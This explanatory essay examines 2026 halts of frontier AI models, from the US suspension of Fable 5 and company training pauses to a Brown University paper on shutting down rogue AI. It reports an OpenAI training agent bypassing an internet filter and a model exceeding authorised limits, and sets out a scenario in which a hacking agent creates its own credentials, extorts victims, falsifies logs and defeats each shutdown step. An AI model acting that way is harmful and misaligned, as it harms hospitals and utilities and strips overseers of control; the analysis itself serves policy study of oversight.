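Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government could argue that, because of distillation, giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. The essay replies that export rules already cover a similar case. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain".

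An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls. The weak legal basis didn't delay the recall, because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. A company that believed its survival was at stake might have asked a judge to suspend the order. That is a reason to want a clear statute even if the existing law worked this time.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that the directive did not meet that standard. It also warned that applying the directive's own standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases, since no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

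Members of Congress had similar complaints about the process. On 18 June a group of House members asked who in the administration would decide whether access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said they didn't have to.

The secrecy also makes a political motive hard to rule out. Spencer Fane's lawyers describe Amodei as a target of the administration and note that Lutnick addressed his final letter to another Anthropic executive. This doesn't show that the government was punishing the company, but a published finding with evidence would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss. The bill from Lieu and Moran would at least require a report to Congress.

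Other developers noticed the government's use of this power. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. The request was formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate before a release. Using the power once may therefore have made later orders less necessary, which is good for safety if officials judge the risks well and bad for everyone if they don't.

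### What allies concluded

Lutnick's order treated a hospital in Toronto the same as a hacker in Shanghai. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country would have "done something wrong" if it simply accepted this and didn't diversify. The article also quotes a French presidential candidate, who said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

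The State Department tried to limit the damage. In a 16 July cable reviewed by Reuters, it told diplomats to push back against talk of an American kill switch. The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk* quotes the cable as saying, "There is no government 'magic button'." The department argued that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch. It also told diplomats to describe foreign efforts to build rival AI from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

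The cable was right that Washington has no button to turn the models off, since Anthropic did that itself, but the result still worried European politicians. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real kill switch and was "more than willing to use it". His colleague Aura Salla said Europe couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations said the administration's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friends made its reassurances hard to believe.

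Some of this was avoidable. The order looked like a trade weapon because it named only foreigners. If Lutnick had instead asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone until it fixed the jailbreak, the practical effect would have been almost the same, but the request would have looked like a product recall. H.R. 9917 is better in this respect because its triggers depend on what the system did, not on who was using it.

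Even a well-designed recall would leave allies dependent on a decision made in Washington. If they respond by switching to Chinese or European models, future American recalls will protect fewer people. Each recall that surprises foreign customers may make the next one a little less useful, as with chip controls.

### Whether rivals gained

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, reacted fastest. It launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic turned off Fable and promised to release the weights, so that no government could take the model away from its users. Its co-founder Tang Jie called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable".

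Zhipu's shares rose by nearly 48% at one point on the following Monday, according to Huxiu's *Claude Fable5被禁引市场分化* (2026), and by 18 June they had gained 91% since the ban. Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gained only 25%, so investors were not buying all Chinese AI companies equally. Within a week, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led the rankings of openly available models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

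This is evidence of publicity more than of technical progress. Zhipu must have finished most of the work on GLM-5.2 before the ban, and Fable was never eligible for a ranking of open models. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, still described American models as having a significant technological lead. Thorbecke notes that DeepSeek stayed at the top of one usage ranking, but DeepSeek had also just made a 75% discount permanent.

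Anthropic shows no sign of lasting harm among business customers. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, the largest gain of any company. OpenAI's share rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

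Some customers are building on Chinese models. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but based its newest model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, possibly because of its price or performance. Ramp's figures also wouldn't show a ministry in Paris that decided in June to avoid American AI in its next contract, so losses abroad could take years to appear.

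The suspension probably affected the technical lead even less. Lutnick restricted access and left Anthropic free to train new models, although the rule about foreign staff may have disrupted its research. Chinese companies also had 18 fewer days to copy Fable.

### When companies stopped themselves

The companies paused some of their own work after the summer's break-ins. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had already stopped its cyber evaluations in July, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A training environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a program, on which a model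 practises.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

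OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

| Who stopped | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, after the Commerce letter | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days; 14 for some users of Mythos |
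| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

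These decisions carry a commercial risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and either could lose ground to the other in a few weeks. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." According to AP, OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public this year while it works on safety, though it may have other reasons for the delay.

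They risked much less against China. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and the August pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work. A company that accepts a two-week delay might still refuse a six-month one. The September pause is more interesting because OpenAI tied its end to safeguards, accepting that the fix might take longer than it hoped, though OpenAI also decides when the safeguards are good enough.

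All of these stops followed an incident or a worrying test. That is how a shutdown capability should work, but nobody has yet seen a leading company stop because of a danger it only predicted. Outsiders also learned about the pauses mainly from the companies. The companies' word may satisfy customers, but a Chinese official who suspects a trick would want to see the data centres.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

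Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The news site Semafor titled its report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops leaves the work to careless ones. This is the lost-influence argument applied to companies, and it has the same weakness, because every company tends to think it is the careful one.

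The new condition also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when no competitor has a significant lead. The danger is greatest then, because competitors are most tempted to take risks. If all the leading companies adopted Anthropic's rule and were three weeks apart, none would have to stop. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts something similar for evenly matched states.

Anthropic's pause that summer is consistent with the policy, because the company halted one kind of training for a few weeks and kept developing models, whereas the old pledge was about halting development. Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down together seems to follow from the same reasoning. He wants coordination because he doesn't expect a company without a clear lead to stop alone.

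The government's conduct fits this pattern. In June it was willing to interrupt one company's product, but in September, when company leaders asked for a general slowdown, it refused because of China. A recall mostly hurts a company and its customers, while a national halt would require the administration to give up something it wants. The June order is therefore good evidence that Washington will recall a model, but almost no evidence that it would order a national halt.

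### If nobody at the company can stop it

In all these cases, a company that controlled the system chose to stop or obeyed an order. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the electricity if a company would not or could not act.

The scenario involves a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that someone can identify. It excludes threats to civilisation, because officials might then ignore the legal obstacles. It also excludes agents that can move to other computers faster than anyone can find them, because cutting the power would not stop them.

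In one scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new login credentials for itself and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't switch it off, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

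Cutting the power is the last of six steps in their account, because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the problem | Developer or the firm running the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
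| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the site | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached; a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

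Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent. A capable system could deceive the people watching it, turn the company's own security tools against it and persuade officials that nothing serious was happening. A hostile system would try to make every earlier step fail, so if they all did, it would not necessarily be bad luck.

They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Officials might not find the right building. Many more sites can run a model than can train one, and they are smaller and harder to notice. Data centres might also keep running on backup power, as they did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Uncertainty about the law and about which institution should act could then use up the remaining time.

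If the company doesn't stop voluntarily, the realistic way to make it stop is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting off grid power a weak backstop at best. A court could order the data centre's operator to turn off the machines, which would also prevent them from running on generators. But a judge would need evidence, and in this scenario the agent has falsified much of it.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. H.R. 9917 seems open to this criticism. In their scenario, the bill would let the government command the original developer, which has no control over the agent. It probably wouldn't cover the mid-sized firm, whose sales are too small, or the data centre's owner, who could at least turn off the machines.
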